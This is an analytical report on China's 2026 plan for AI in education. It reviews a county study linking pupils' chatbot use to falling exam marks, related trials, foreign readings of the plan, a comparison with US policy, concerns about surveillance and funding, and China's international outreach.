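The Kejiaohui agent (科交汇, roughly "science and technology exchange") works on a national trading platform for university inventions. Under measure 9, it should identify companies' needs and match them with research results. Zhou said in April that it matched inventions accurately and made their transfer to industry more efficient, but 陈's report doesn't give the number of matches or sales.

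The plan doesn't describe the method, and Zhou didn't explain it. Systems of this kind usually turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for similar lists. In a simplified example with two numbers, a kettle maker's request for a coating that resists limescale might score 0.8 for coatings and 0.6 for hot water. A patent for lining boiler pipes scores 0.6 and 0.8, and one for car paint scores 1 and 0. Multiplying the request's scores by the corresponding scores for each patent and adding the results gives 0.96 for the pipe lining and 0.80 for the paint. The agent would suggest the lining first, even if the patent never mentions kettles.

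Many university patents have no buyer, so finding the right company is only part of the problem. In China's patent survey for 2022, universities had put 3.9 per cent of their invention patents into production, compared with 48.1 per cent for companies. Academics have often applied for patents to win promotion or finish a project, whether or not anyone wanted the invention.

The ministry is trying to change this. According to Hangzhou Normal University, Zhou said in March 2026 that success in transferring inventions would count when leading universities are evaluated, disciplines are assessed and academics are considered for promotion. This gives researchers a reason to work on things companies can use, but also to sign contracts that lead nowhere. Evaluators should therefore count products in use and the income from them, and give little weight to the number of deals.

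## Homework and exam scores of 26,811 students in one county

The most detailed evidence on AI and Chinese pupils' marks predates the plan and concerns chatbots that pupils chose for themselves. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a working paper from June 2026, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county over thirty school months, from September 2022 to June 2025. Pupils who took up generative AI got better marks for homework and finished it faster, but did much worse in exams.

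The researchers, from Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong, do not name the county. It is in central China and has more than a million inhabitants and an economic output of just under $6,000 per person. The study covers five junior and four senior high schools, which teach 90 per cent of the county's secondary pupils in classes of 50 to 60. Most of the remaining pupils live in remote rural areas.

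In late June 2025 the local education bureau sent pupils a questionnaire through their class chat groups, with questions about when they had started using generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. Teachers told pupils to look up the date they had registered with each AI tool. The bureau also supplied the pupils' marks.

| Data | Pupils | Who sets the work |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly closed-book exams | 26,811 | Teachers at each school |
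| County-wide exams | 8,466, in grades 9 and 12 | The county, with the same paper for all schools |
| Zhongkao or gaokao | 8,341 | The province |
| Weekly homework: marks and completion time | 18,345 | Teachers at each school |

Almost no pupils reported using generative AI in 2022, and few did in 2023. Use rose quickly from September 2024 and again from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. By June 2025 about 80 per cent had started using it. The most popular tools included Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen. Pupils used them most for mathematics (66 per cent) and English (55 per cent), and 30 to 40 per cent used them for other subjects.

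### How the comparison works

Comparing users' exam marks with non-users' could mislead, because the two groups might have differed from the start. Comparing users' marks before and after they took up AI could also mislead, because the later papers might have been harder. Strömberg and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much users' marks had changed since the month before they started, and subtracted the change over the same months among pupils who had still not used AI by June 2025. Because adoption was staggered, they did this for each starting month separately and then averaged the results:

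ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g − 1) | G = g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g − 1) | G = ∞]

Y is a pupil's mark, G is the month in which the pupil started using AI (∞ for never), g is the starting month under study, t is a later month, and E means the average. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", here the effect on pupils who took up AI.

The following figures are invented. A mark of 100 is the average for pupils who do not use AI.

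| Users | Month before starting | Five months after starting | Users' change | Never-users' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who started in October | 100 | 81 | −19 | +1 | −20 |
| 100 who started in January | 102 | 86 | −16 | +1 | −17 |

The average effect for the 300 users is (200 × −20 + 100 × −17) ÷ 300, or −19. This calculation assumes that users would also have gained one point without AI, which economists call the "parallel trends" assumption. Nobody can observe that outcome, so researchers can only look for signs that the assumption is wrong.

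### Better homework, worse exams

| Outcome | Effect of AI use | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | 18% higher | 6 to 10 months |
| Time per assignment | Down from 64 to 45 minutes | 6 to 10 months |
| Monthly exam marks | 20% lower | 6 to 10 months |
| Zhongkao marks | 24% lower | 2 years or more |
| Gaokao marks | 18% lower | 2 years or more |

These are percentages of the average mark, so if non-users averaged 60 out of 100 in an exam, a 20 per cent loss would mean that users averaged 48.

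Monthly exam marks fell gradually for about six months and then levelled off. The effect on the entrance exams took longer to develop, probably because these exams cover several years of lessons, some from before a pupil started using AI. Most users in June 2025 had started fairly recently, so their average loss in the entrance exams was only about 7 per cent.

The losses in monthly exams varied considerably between groups of pupils.

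| Pupils | Change in monthly exam marks |
|---|---|
| Using AI for up to 1 hour a week | −5% |
| Using AI for 5 hours a week or more | −30% |
| Junior high | −24% |
| Senior high | −17% |
| Girls | −18% |
| Boys | −22% |
| Lowest third by marks in September 2022 | −16% |
| Highest third by marks in September 2022 | −24% |

Boys lost more mainly because they used AI for more hours. Teachers told the researchers that senior high pupils did more of their work under supervision and had less freedom to use AI.

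### Who hands homework to AI

The bureau's online platform records when a pupil opens an assignment and when they submit it. Pupils who did not use AI generally took at least 50 minutes. Strömberg and colleagues therefore classified AI users who took less than 50 minutes as outsourcing homework to AI, and those who took less than 45 as outsourcing all of it. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent took less than 50 minutes and 50 per cent took less than 45. Their homework marks were about the same as AI tools' scores on similar questions, but their exam marks were very low.

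*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay by Benjamin Riley, mistakenly applied the 50 per cent figure to all pupils. The revised version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026), correctly applied it only to AI users after five months. About 80 per cent of pupils used AI, so the share of all pupils would be at most about 40 per cent.

AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time, and got higher homework marks. They had not been unusually strong pupils before they started using AI. Equal exam marks for equal time are not a gain in learning, so these results don't support some commentators' conclusion that AI helps those who use it intelligently. Riley rejects that conclusion and calls AI "fundamentally harmful" to learning, which is too strong because about a fifth of experienced users seem to have lost little.

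These figures do not show that making pupils spend longer on homework would restore their marks. Supervision might help the other pupils if the careful users had stricter parents, but those pupils would need teaching if the careful users knew better how to learn with AI.

Lost homework time alone can hardly explain the fall in exam marks. The researchers estimate that AI saved pupils 2.2 to 2.8 of the 42 to 44 hours they studied each week, or 5 to 6 per cent, yet exam marks fell by 20 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues point out that practising from memory is an especially effective way to learn. They also suspect that the same pupils used AI for weekday tasks and got less out of lessons. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers measured neither.

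The pattern across subjects is also puzzling. Marks fell by an average of 27 per cent in the social sciences, especially politics and geography, by 22 per cent in mathematics and science, by 17 per cent in English and by 9 per cent in Chinese. But at most 40 per cent of pupils, about half of all AI users, used AI for politics. If only those pupils lost marks in politics, they must have lost more than half their marks on average. More likely, AI use or something that came with it also harmed learning in subjects where pupils did not use AI.

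### Why 1.4 standard deviations becomes 0.7

Strömberg and colleagues put the fall in monthly exam scores at 1.4 standard deviations, a measure of how widely marks are spread. A fall that large would move an average pupil from 25th place to about 46th in a class of 50 where nobody else used AI.

This figure is so high partly because it uses each pupil's average across seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less than marks in one subject because a pupil's strong and weak subjects offset each other. In the county's data, the standard deviation is 14.7 for the averages and about 29 for a typical single subject, so a fall of 20 is 1.4 standard deviations for the averages but 0.7 for a single subject. In mathematics, the fall of 22 per cent equals 0.84 standard deviations.

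Averaging does not usually reduce the spread this much. The average of eight subjects with equal spread has half the spread of a single subject only if the subjects correlate at about 0.14. School marks normally correlate at 0.5 or more, since pupils who do well in physics tend to do well in chemistry. At 0.5, the average would keep three quarters of the spread, and the fall would be about 0.9 standard deviations. Changes in the difficulty of individual papers could explain part of the low correlation, because they partly cancel out in the average.

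Even 0.7 standard deviations would be a very large effect. Gabriel Demombynes's World Bank blog post *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares the study with a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which raised results by 0.31 standard deviations. Riley cites estimates that American pupils lost 0.25 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.13 in reading during the pandemic.

### Checks that support the finding

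Before the future users took up AI, their marks were almost identical to those of pupils who never used it, and the two groups' marks moved in parallel. The groups also had similar family backgrounds. Among grade 12 pupils, the 2022 zhongkao results of the two groups did not differ.

Strömberg and colleagues tried several statistical models and different comparison groups, and the estimated fall stayed between 19.8 and 20.1 per cent. The estimate is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but every version depends on some form of the parallel-trends assumption.

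The study also considered whether teachers had changed their exams in response to AI. Marks fell by 23 per cent on the county-wide papers, which were the same for every school. Non-users' marks did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI, so there was no sign that users were lowering non-users' marks.

Another possible explanation is that something else, such as Demombynes's example of parents leaving to work in a distant city, both lowered pupils' marks and led them to use AI. But the data include only five pupils whose marks fell by more than 20 per cent over six months without using AI. Demombynes concludes that such events probably played a minor role, though the true effect could be somewhat smaller than estimated.

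Getting a first smartphone might also explain part of the fall, because it gives a pupil games and videos as well as chatbots. But many pupils must have got a phone in 2022 and 2023 without starting to use AI, and their marks did not fall sharply.

### The problem with the dates

*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026) lists several limitations. Pupils reported their own AI use. The platform measured homework time only indirectly, so an assignment that a pupil opens before dinner and submits afterwards, for example, appears to take longer than it did. The paper also contains little about the quality of the exams.

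Strömberg and colleagues discuss errors in the starting dates that pupils gave. If the dates were too late, marks would have begun to fall before the reported start, but they did not. Dates that were too early, for example because pupils registered long before using a tool regularly, would make the effect seem to build up more slowly than it really did.

But some of the earliest dates are hard to believe. One group said they had started using generative AI in October 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022 and did not offer it in mainland China. Doubao followed in August 2023 and Qwen a month later. Earlier text generators existed, and the researchers say that some pupils used a VPN to get around China's internet controls and reach OpenAI's GPT. It is still unlikely that many pupils in a fairly poor inland county were doing their homework with AI in the autumn of 2022.

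This casts doubt on one of the paper's more hopeful findings, that the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting to AI, but the largest losses appear when chatbots were weakest and hardest to get. The October 2022 group shows a similar loss. If these pupils had given the wrong dates, their marks should not have fallen until they really started. Either a few pupils lost a quarter of their marks within about three months of ChatGPT's release, or something else lowered their marks.

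The entrance exam results have the same weakness. A pupil with two years of AI use before the exams of June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed. The losses of 24 and 18 per cent are therefore less reliable than the 20 per cent fall in monthly exams. That figure includes pupils who started as late as December 2024, when good Chinese chatbots were free.

Other features of the data also need checking. Non-users had only five large falls, which is very few for a county with so many teenagers, some of whom must have become seriously ill or stopped studying. Almost no non-users finished homework quickly, which is odd because pupils could copy from classmates or use apps that find answers from a photo long before chatbots. About three quarters of the families have recorded incomes below 1,000 yuan a month, although the county's economic output is around 3,500 yuan a month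 per person.

It is also surprising that schools did not react more strongly. The researchers explain that a subject teacher sees marks in only one subject, where falls of this size are fairly common. They also estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4 per cent by June 2024, though the drop reached 9.9 per cent a year later. But Chinese classes have a head teacher who follows results in all subjects and would probably notice a pupil who fell from the middle of the class almost to the bottom.

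None of this shows that the main finding is wrong, but another team should check the original records and repeat the study in a second county, preferably using AI companies' registration logs (with families' consent) instead of pupils' memories.

### Did AI cause the fall?

Press reports disagree on whether the study shows that AI caused the drop in exam scores. Zhang wrote in the South China Morning Post report *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (2026) that AI "harmed long-term learning". Duke Kunshan University's newsletter *AI × Learning* (2026) described the paper as possibly the first large causal study of generative AI in schools. But Stan wrote in the summary of Reuters's investigation that the study does not show that AI caused the drop.

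The disagreement is mostly about what counts as proof. Nobody randomly assigned pupils to use AI, so Stan is right by the standard of a medical trial. Economists often accept a causal claim without random assignment if the groups followed parallel trends beforehand and other explanations fail, and Strömberg and colleagues make their claim on that basis. They are more cautious about the entrance exams, for which each pupil has only one or two results.

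The paper is much stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation. AI use came before the fall in exam marks, heavier users' marks fell more, and copying would produce this pattern of better homework and worse exams. Handing homework to AI therefore probably harmed many pupils' learning, though the exact size of the harm is much less certain.

### A survey of 320,000 pupils

Stan also reports on a national survey of more than 320,000 pupils. Those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower than lighter users on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity. Stan does not name the survey's authors, give the size of the differences or say whether the scores came from tests or pupils' own ratings.

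The survey covers about twelve times as many pupils as the county study but is weaker evidence of cause and effect. Pupils who already struggle with comprehension may turn to AI more often, which would produce the same result even if AI did no harm. Separating the two explanations would require scores from before the pupils started using AI.

An international comparison has the same limitation. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), pupils who used AI to draft texts for writing assignments every day or almost every day scored 481 on a science test, while those who never or almost never did scored 509. If these are scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, the gap is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, less than half the county study's estimate for a typical subject.

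Heavy use is also less common nationally than the county's figures might suggest. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports that nearly one in five pupils used AI regularly in the 2025 survey of more than 8,500 respondents, which included primary pupils.

### Trials in which AI helped

Randomised trials show that AI does not have to reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot with roughly 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, in two sessions about a week apart. The students had to learn a new concept and show in writing that they understood it. The results showed that such a chatbot can improve learning.

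In the Nigerian trial that Demombynes cites, secondary pupils worked with a chatbot in after-school sessions under a teacher's guidance. Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students also learned more with a specially designed AI tutor. Researchers or teachers organised the work with AI in all three trials, whereas a pupil doing weekend homework alone can use AI just to finish sooner.

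Contractor and Reyes similarly warn that, despite their own result, wider use of AI could reduce learning overall because students may use it to save time on other work.

In the trial in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues, the chatbot that gave answers raised practice marks by 48 per cent before the 17 per cent fall in the exam, a pattern close to the county's. The tutor that gave hints raised practice marks by 127 per cent and largely avoided the fall. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* attributes this to the limits and guidance teachers had provided.

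The loss in Turkey appeared in the same session, but in the county it took about six months to develop fully. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils in the county needed time to learn how to get complete homework from a general chatbot. The Turkish pupils had a tool that already contained the exercises.

Data from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform used from fifth grade to college, also fit the county's pattern. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study by Sina Rismanchian and colleagues of millions of interactions with the platform. Since ChatGPT's release, many students seem to finish assignments faster but learn less from them.

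Reviews that combine many trials are more favourable. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on University Students' Academic Performance*, a Chinese analysis of 39 experiments and similar studies, found moderate gains. But the reliability of such averages depends on the quality of the studies included. A journal has retracted a widely shared analysis by Wang and Fan that reported large benefits from ChatGPT, according to the National Education Policy Center. Riley reports that a Stanford review found credible causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 studies of AI in education.

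### What the study means for the plan

The county study does not evaluate the plan. Its data end in June 2025, ten months before the plan's publication and only a month after the national rule against submitting copied AI output. It covers general chatbots that pupils chose to use, whereas the plan mostly promotes tools that schools or the state would choose.

However, it points to a difficulty for the learning companions in measure 6. Free AI tutors already existed in China, but most of the county's users preferred tools that gave them the answer. Improving a companion that guides pupils with questions will not help those who choose to get their finished homework from Doubao in a few minutes instead.

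The study also strengthens the case against basing the student digital record on work done at home. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks tended to go with lower exam marks, so the software could rate the pupils who copied most as the strongest.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling pupils what they lose by outsourcing their homework, giving more weight to closed-book tests, and having parents and teachers monitor time and effort instead of homework marks. Giving tests more weight would conflict with the leadership's wish to move away from "test scores above all else". Short quizzes in class that do not count towards admission would fit better, since teachers could see which pupils had learned the material without adding another high-stakes exam.

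Schools could also have pupils do more homework in supervised after-school sessions. The smaller losses in senior high school suggest this might help, and supervision also mattered in the older trials of learning software in rural China. It would take up teachers' time but require no new devices.

The Ministry of Education could test both ideas under measure 13, which provides for social experiments with AI. It could randomly assign classes to weekly quizzes, supervised homework or no change, and compare their exam marks after a year. If AI lowers marks by close to 20 per cent, a few dozen classes in each group should be enough to show whether either remedy recovers even a quarter of the loss.

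## How the plan has been read abroad

Most foreign readers know the plan only from summaries, because CSET's full English translation did not appear until 13 July 2026, three months after the ministry posted the Chinese text. Some commentators say the plan puts China ahead of the West in preparing workers, while others call it a tool of state control, a model for other countries, or more than Chinese schools can manage. Much of what they write is about China's wider use of AI in schools, and some of it predates the plan.

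### The Reuters investigation

The most thorough foreign account is *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, by the Reuters journalists Laurie Chen and Xiuyuan Ning. Over several weeks they visited schools, interviewed more than a dozen educators, parents and experts, and reviewed more than 100 academic papers and government procurement records. They also compared the provinces' plans for AI in education. They found a "sweeping but uneven" effort, with little agreement on what AI literacy means or how schools should teach and measure it.

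The investigation's strongest evidence is on what officials intend to do and buy, because plans and tenders record this directly. Its evidence on what happens in lessons is weaker, because a dozen or so interviews cannot represent almost 200 million pupils, and Beijing New Talent Academy, which gave the reporters rare access, is far from typical. The education ministry did not answer the reporters' questions. Still, the provincial documents alone support the word "uneven", since more than half of the provinces had no binding plan.

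Readers of Chinese got different versions of the article depending on where they read it. 凤凰网's *13岁学生用AI做出200款应用* (2026), a digest on a Chinese news site, kept the warning that pupils may hand their thinking to AI. It dropped the "uneven" verdict, the note that Reuters could not verify the results at Funan's rural high school, and the study of nearly 27,000 teenagers whose exam marks fell. It still calls the survey of 320,000 pupils "another" survey, although it mentions no other study before it. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reported both studies and put "cognitive outsourcing" and "device addiction" in its headline. The headline also describes China as throwing money at the experiment. The $31 million that Reuters traced comes to about 15 cents per pupil, although the actual total is probably much higher.

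凤凰网 also translated Funan's "university admission rate" as 本科上线率, the share of pupils whose marks reach the cutoff for bachelor's courses. The headmaster's 90 per cent would then be that share, but the translator may have been guessing.

The digest ends with Rita Luan, a mother in Beijing, whose daughter must think about a mathematics problem for 15 minutes before asking the chatbot Doubao, then solve it again without AI a few days later. The second rule is more useful because it shows whether she learned the method.

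### Common mistakes about the plan

Some foreign reports describe the plan as stricter or more uniform than it is. It is a ministerial circular, not a law, although the English edition often uses "shall". The table compares other claims with the documents.

| Claim | What the documents provide |
|---|---|
| Every pupil will be AI-literate by 2030 | A 2024 notice aims to make AI lessons almost universal by 2030; the plan aims for a lasting system for raising literacy |
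| China made AI lessons compulsory nationwide in 2025 | Localities set their own requirements and lesson hours |
| The plan demands "100% coverage by 2030" | Measure 5 calls for all teachers to receive training, without a year |
| The target year is 2035 | The target year is 2030; 2035 belongs to the broader education outline |
| China has moved from pilots to full implementation | The plan still calls for pilots, including for digital textbooks |

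The claim about universal literacy appears in a headline by Stan and, in similar words, in the Reuters article. CSET's translation of the 2024 notice refers to universal AI education. That is easier to achieve, because a school can give every child a lesson without every child understanding it.

The claim about 2025 comes from the education chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The chapter's opening highlights present China as having introduced a national mandate. The chapter later describes the requirement as applying only to Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou, which is much closer to how the system works.

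The "100% coverage" claim comes from AcademicJobs, a recruitment site. It also credits Tsinghua University with more than 100 AI courses and 13,000 students, the same figures Fudan University gives for itself. *China Launches National Plan To Boost AI Education Globally* (Asia Education Review, 2026) gives the wrong target year. The last claim in the table comes from Xinhua, so Chinese state media can overstate the plan too.

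*MoE releases new AI + Education plan* (2026), a note by Trivium China, a firm that tracks Chinese policy, calls the document a "five-year action plan". The label is reasonable shorthand for 2026 to 2030, but the ministry does not use it, and the document is separate from the national Five-Year Plan.

### A lead in preparing workers

Reuters reports that China's state-led effort "far outpaces" Western efforts, and that the government hopes early exposure to AI will produce the inventors it needs to compete with the United States. Asia Education Review also emphasises the future workforce. China Policy's *AI in education* describes AI as critical to President Xi Jinping's goal of "high-quality development" and universities as under pressure to match their majors to industry's needs.

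The plan supports this reading, since its measures for universities, vocational colleges and adult courses all refer to jobs or industry. But the plan shows only that China has a more detailed policy than most countries, not that its workers are better prepared. Xinhua goes further, saying China is "miles ahead of most peers" because of its large-scale experiments. The article cites conference speeches and companies' own figures but doesn't compare test results between countries. The OECD's 2029 PISA tests, which are due to include media and AI literacy, may allow a fairer comparison if mainland Chinese schools take part.

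Joe Liu Cheuk Yin, who heads an AI business association in Macao, told Man that new AI tools appear almost every month while schools need years to revise a curriculum. Liu sees the plan as an attempt to close this gap. But a child who started primary school in September 2026 will finish grade 12 in 2038, and nobody can say which AI tools employers will use then. Liu expects the ability to ask good questions and judge information to matter most, and these skills should stay useful longer than training in any product.

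### How the United States compares

The American government has similar aims but much less power over schools. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*. According to Stanford HAI, the order created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and called for partnerships with companies to supply teaching materials. It also directed federal agencies to favour AI in grants for research, teacher training and apprenticeships. The president could not prescribe AI lessons, because federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling what schools teach.

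| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| National document | Plan by five government bodies, 2026 | Presidential order, 2025 |
| Who sets AI lessons | Provinces and cities, with national guides | States and school districts |
| Regional rules | Nearly half of provinces have binding plans | 30 states have guidance, mostly non-binding |
| Content | National literacy framework for three stages | Computer science standards with substantial AI content in six states |
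| Teachers | National training; AI planned for the qualification exam | No state-level standards for AI training; five states fund it |

The American figures are from January 2026. Reuters simplified when it cited Stanford on a lack of dedicated funding, because according to the same chapter, five states had set aside money to train teachers in AI. Some American policy is also mandatory. A 2025 Ohio law, for example, requires every school district to adopt a policy on AI use by July 2026.

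What American children learn about AI depends heavily on their state. Ohio's computer science standards include AI from kindergarten, while Arkansas covers it in an optional high school course. Even good standards reach few pupils if the subject is optional. Boston's *AI in Academia* reports that only 6.1 per cent of students in 42 states were taking computer science in 2024–25. A required lesson in Beijing should reach many more children, even if it is taught only once a month.

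A national plan is particularly useful for things a country needs to make only once. China can put one course on a free platform for every village school, or add AI to one qualification exam, whereas American reformers would have to persuade fifty states. A national framework also gives publishers and teacher-training colleges something to work towards. But the plan cannot make provinces equally rich or create skilled teachers. Education funding in China is more decentralised than it looks from abroad, because local governments pay about 85 per cent of public education spending, according to ChinaTalk.

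Under the American system, a bad idea in one state need not affect the others, and researchers can compare states that made different choices. Such comparisons require good data, which Stanford HAI found to be scarce. Chinese provinces also differ enough for useful comparisons, but officials would have to publish the results. Leaving decisions to each school, however, causes confusion. Only about half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI, and 47 per cent of students have wanted to use AI for schoolwork without knowing whether they were allowed to.

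The difference may shrink. The American association of computer science teachers planned new standards for 2026 with much more AI in them, and Stanford HAI expects most states to adopt something similar within five years, which is about when China's plan ends. The United Arab Emirates also already requires AI lessons in every grade, which qualifies Reuters' claim that China's official coordination is "unseen elsewhere".

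### A tool of state control

Critics who read the plan as a tool of control raise two separate concerns, monitoring and indoctrination. CSET's summary mentions classroom surveillance but leaves out the large models for ideological and political education in measure 6, although these are much clearer evidence of political purpose.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published its criticism of monitoring shortly before the plan appeared. The criticism discusses a May 2025 white paper in which the education ministry proposed using data on pupils' studies, practical activities and daily lives to build a profile of each child. Measure 12 keeps the profiles but describes them only as a way to choose learning resources, and does not mention daily life. The plan is therefore narrower than the white paper on this point, though it does not forbid wider data collection.

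ChinaTalk also takes examples from a white paper by Alibaba's cloud division, which has an interest in selling such systems. At a primary school in Chengdu, cameras record pupils' expressions to estimate their attention. At another in Wuhan, an AI assessment of more than 800 pupils identified 15 with unhealthy mood swings and three with serious psychological problems. ChinaTalk warns that these accounts are partly propaganda and that the equipment in most schools is far from total surveillance. It considers the important point to be that Alibaba presents such monitoring as desirable. European newspapers have concentrated on a case with visible results, in which cameras at Nanjing University counted raised heads.

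The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, makes the argument about indoctrination in *AI Joins China's Primary Schools* (2025), written almost a year before the plan, after Beijing had announced its AI lessons. The group argues that Chinese schools demand technical and analytical ability within limits of political obedience. It cites the 2023 patriotic education law and a study that found a gap between the critical thinking promised in national policies and the content of curriculum documents.

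The plan supports this argument more than it supports the monitoring argument. The five bodies want pupils to learn "how to think", but they also place the whole programme under the Party's leadership. These aims conflict when the subject is the Party itself. China Media Project accepts that the system does not necessarily prevent innovation, so political limits are a poor reason to expect that China will fail to train good engineers.

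### More than schools can manage

ChinaTalk mainly objects that the central government announces AI programmes without paying for them. Poor counties have small budgets, and AI tools need subscriptions and technical support every year. One contract for the city of Bengbu, in Anhui, gave iFLYTEK 1.586 billion yuan to equip 875 schools, which have 400,000 pupils in total. ChinaTalk puts this at about 800 yuan per pupil a year, nearly eight times what the central government has paid for a primary pupil's textbooks.

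This worry has precedents. In the early 2000s, Chinese governments spent nearly 2 billion yuan on DVD players, satellite receivers and internet equipment for rural pilot schools but left training and maintenance to the schools, and much of the equipment fell out of use. More recently, a school in Gansu reportedly spent two thirds of its budget on internet fees.

ChinaTalk's figure for missing equipment is less convincing. It reports that rural schools need another 8.5 million computers and that the official standard is one computer for every 15 pupils. At that ratio, 8.5 million computers would serve 127.5 million pupils, more than four fifths of everyone in grades 1 to 9. Only about half of Chinese children go to rural schools, so the figure must be wrong or based on a different standard. Rural schools may still lack computers, but the size of the shortage is uncertain.

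The staff shortage may be harder to solve. Leo He, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution who worked in rural China, told ChinaTalk about schools where one poorly qualified teacher teaches every subject to 20 children of different ages. The ministry has had university students and staff teach such schools online. Its white paper reports more than 10,000 hours of lessons for 252 schools, or only about 40 hours per school.

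These objections apply to the plan too, since it has no budget. However, it has somewhat more weight than a white paper. The state planning agency, one of the five issuers, has promised to support suitable projects, which could bring money to some poor regions. The plan also offers counties free courses and AI agents. Teaching children about AI, which needs a few shared devices, is therefore a more realistic goal than giving every child a personal AI tutor.

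Even fully equipping schools might not make the system fairer. The anthropologist Andrew Kipnis told ChinaTalk that education reform is a priority for the Party because families who hope for a university place feel they have a stake in the system. But universities admit students largely by rank, so if AI raised every pupil's gaokao mark by ten points, the same pupils would get the places.

### China's aims abroad

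The Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners want to make China's digital education more influential abroad (measure 15). They plan to keep holding three international conferences, strengthen three alliances, and share AI courses, education models and agents in several languages. They also want to help write international rules, especially through UNESCO. The World Digital Education Conference in Hangzhou, a month after the plan came out, was an early example of these efforts.

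| Method | Example from Hangzhou |
|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 850 guests from 65 countries and regions |
| Shared courses | A section for adult learners on the international version of China's national platform |
| Teacher training | A digital literacy programme for teachers in developing countries |
| Teaching abroad | An agreement for an Open University of China centre in Gqeberha, South Africa |
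| Rules and standards | The Hangzhou Initiative on AI education, an ethics framework and two technical standards |

These examples come from Beijing Normal University's collection of conference reports, which a Chinese-led alliance compiled. They show activity, but not how many foreign teachers finished the training or how many schools use the courses.

The technical standards could have the most lasting effect. If a country required new school software to meet the World Digital Education Alliance's standard for AI applications, Chinese companies that already follow it could bid at once, while others would have to adapt their products. The alliance has foreign members, but its chair is the president of Beijing Normal University, and the office that runs its standards committee grew out of the Chinese education ministry's standards office. The alliance's standards are voluntary, so their effect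 depends on foreign governments choosing to use them.

UNESCO gives China a wider audience, and China will have less competition there if the United States leaves at the end of 2026, as it announced in July 2025. UNESCO's guidance on AI in education is not binding, but it can shape the policies of countries that lack the staff to write their own.

Sharing models raises harder questions than sharing standards. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a version for foreign schools would not automatically need the same political filters. But a model trained on politically selected texts may leave out the same topics even without a filter. Ministries in other countries should test a model on their own history and languages before adopting it.

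### How other governments have responded

Several foreign officials praised China in interviews in the same Beijing Normal University collection. South Africa's minister of higher education, Buti Manamela, said China had set an example for developing countries. Andreas Schleicher, who heads the OECD's education directorate, called China a laboratory for the education of the future. The organisers chose these guests and published their remarks, so the collection is a poor guide to wider foreign opinion. Other countries can learn from China's experiments only if they also hear about the failures.

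Some of the interest is practical, though it stops short of a decision to copy the plan. An official of New Zealand's agency for international education, which recruits students from China and other countries, expects AI in education to become an important area of cooperation. The British Council's head in China offered to work with Chinese partners on standards, courses and teacher training for vocational education.

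Other speakers were more cautious. Sobhi Tawil of UNESCO said in Hangzhou that countries should invest more in the abilities of teachers and pupils rather than simply chase algorithms and devices. According to Xinhua, Tonga's education minister, Mo'ale 'Otunuku, warned a conference in Beijing in August that AI could make cultures more alike, and urged countries to develop systems that respect their own languages and traditional knowledge. Translating a Chinese or American course into Tongan would only partly meet this goal.

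Many governments already had their own approaches before the plan appeared. According to Stanford HAI, Estonia is testing AI learning applications with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers, and Greece is working with OpenAI to train secondary teachers. ChinaTalk notes that Japan promised every pupil a device before introducing AI teaching tools. South Korea's national AI textbooks lost their official status within months. Countries with poor schools might do better to borrow single elements of China's approach, such as free national courses, than to adopt all of it.

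Macao, a Chinese special administrative region with its own school system, has gone furthest in adapting the plan. From the 2026/27 school year, its education bureau is paying for "AI experimental classrooms" through an existing grant scheme, according to Man. The bureau is also introducing AI teaching materials and a platform that stores questions, assembles exam papers and marks them, much as measure 8 proposes.

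Yi Dai of the City University of Macau, whose team has public research funding, is developing a more ambitious system. General models often do poorly in classical Chinese and advanced mathematics, so the team transfers a large model's reasoning to smaller ones and trains them on local textbooks and exam standards. The smaller models are cheaper to run and can match what Macao's pupils have to learn. Other small school systems could use the same method.

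The system also tracks eye movements and blinking. If a pupil has studied for about 45 minutes and starts to blink less, a sign of tired eyes, the system changes the screen's colour and apparent distance. Dai calls the national plan a "powerful blueprint" but warns that highly personalised lessons could weaken pupils' resilience and the shared experience of a class.
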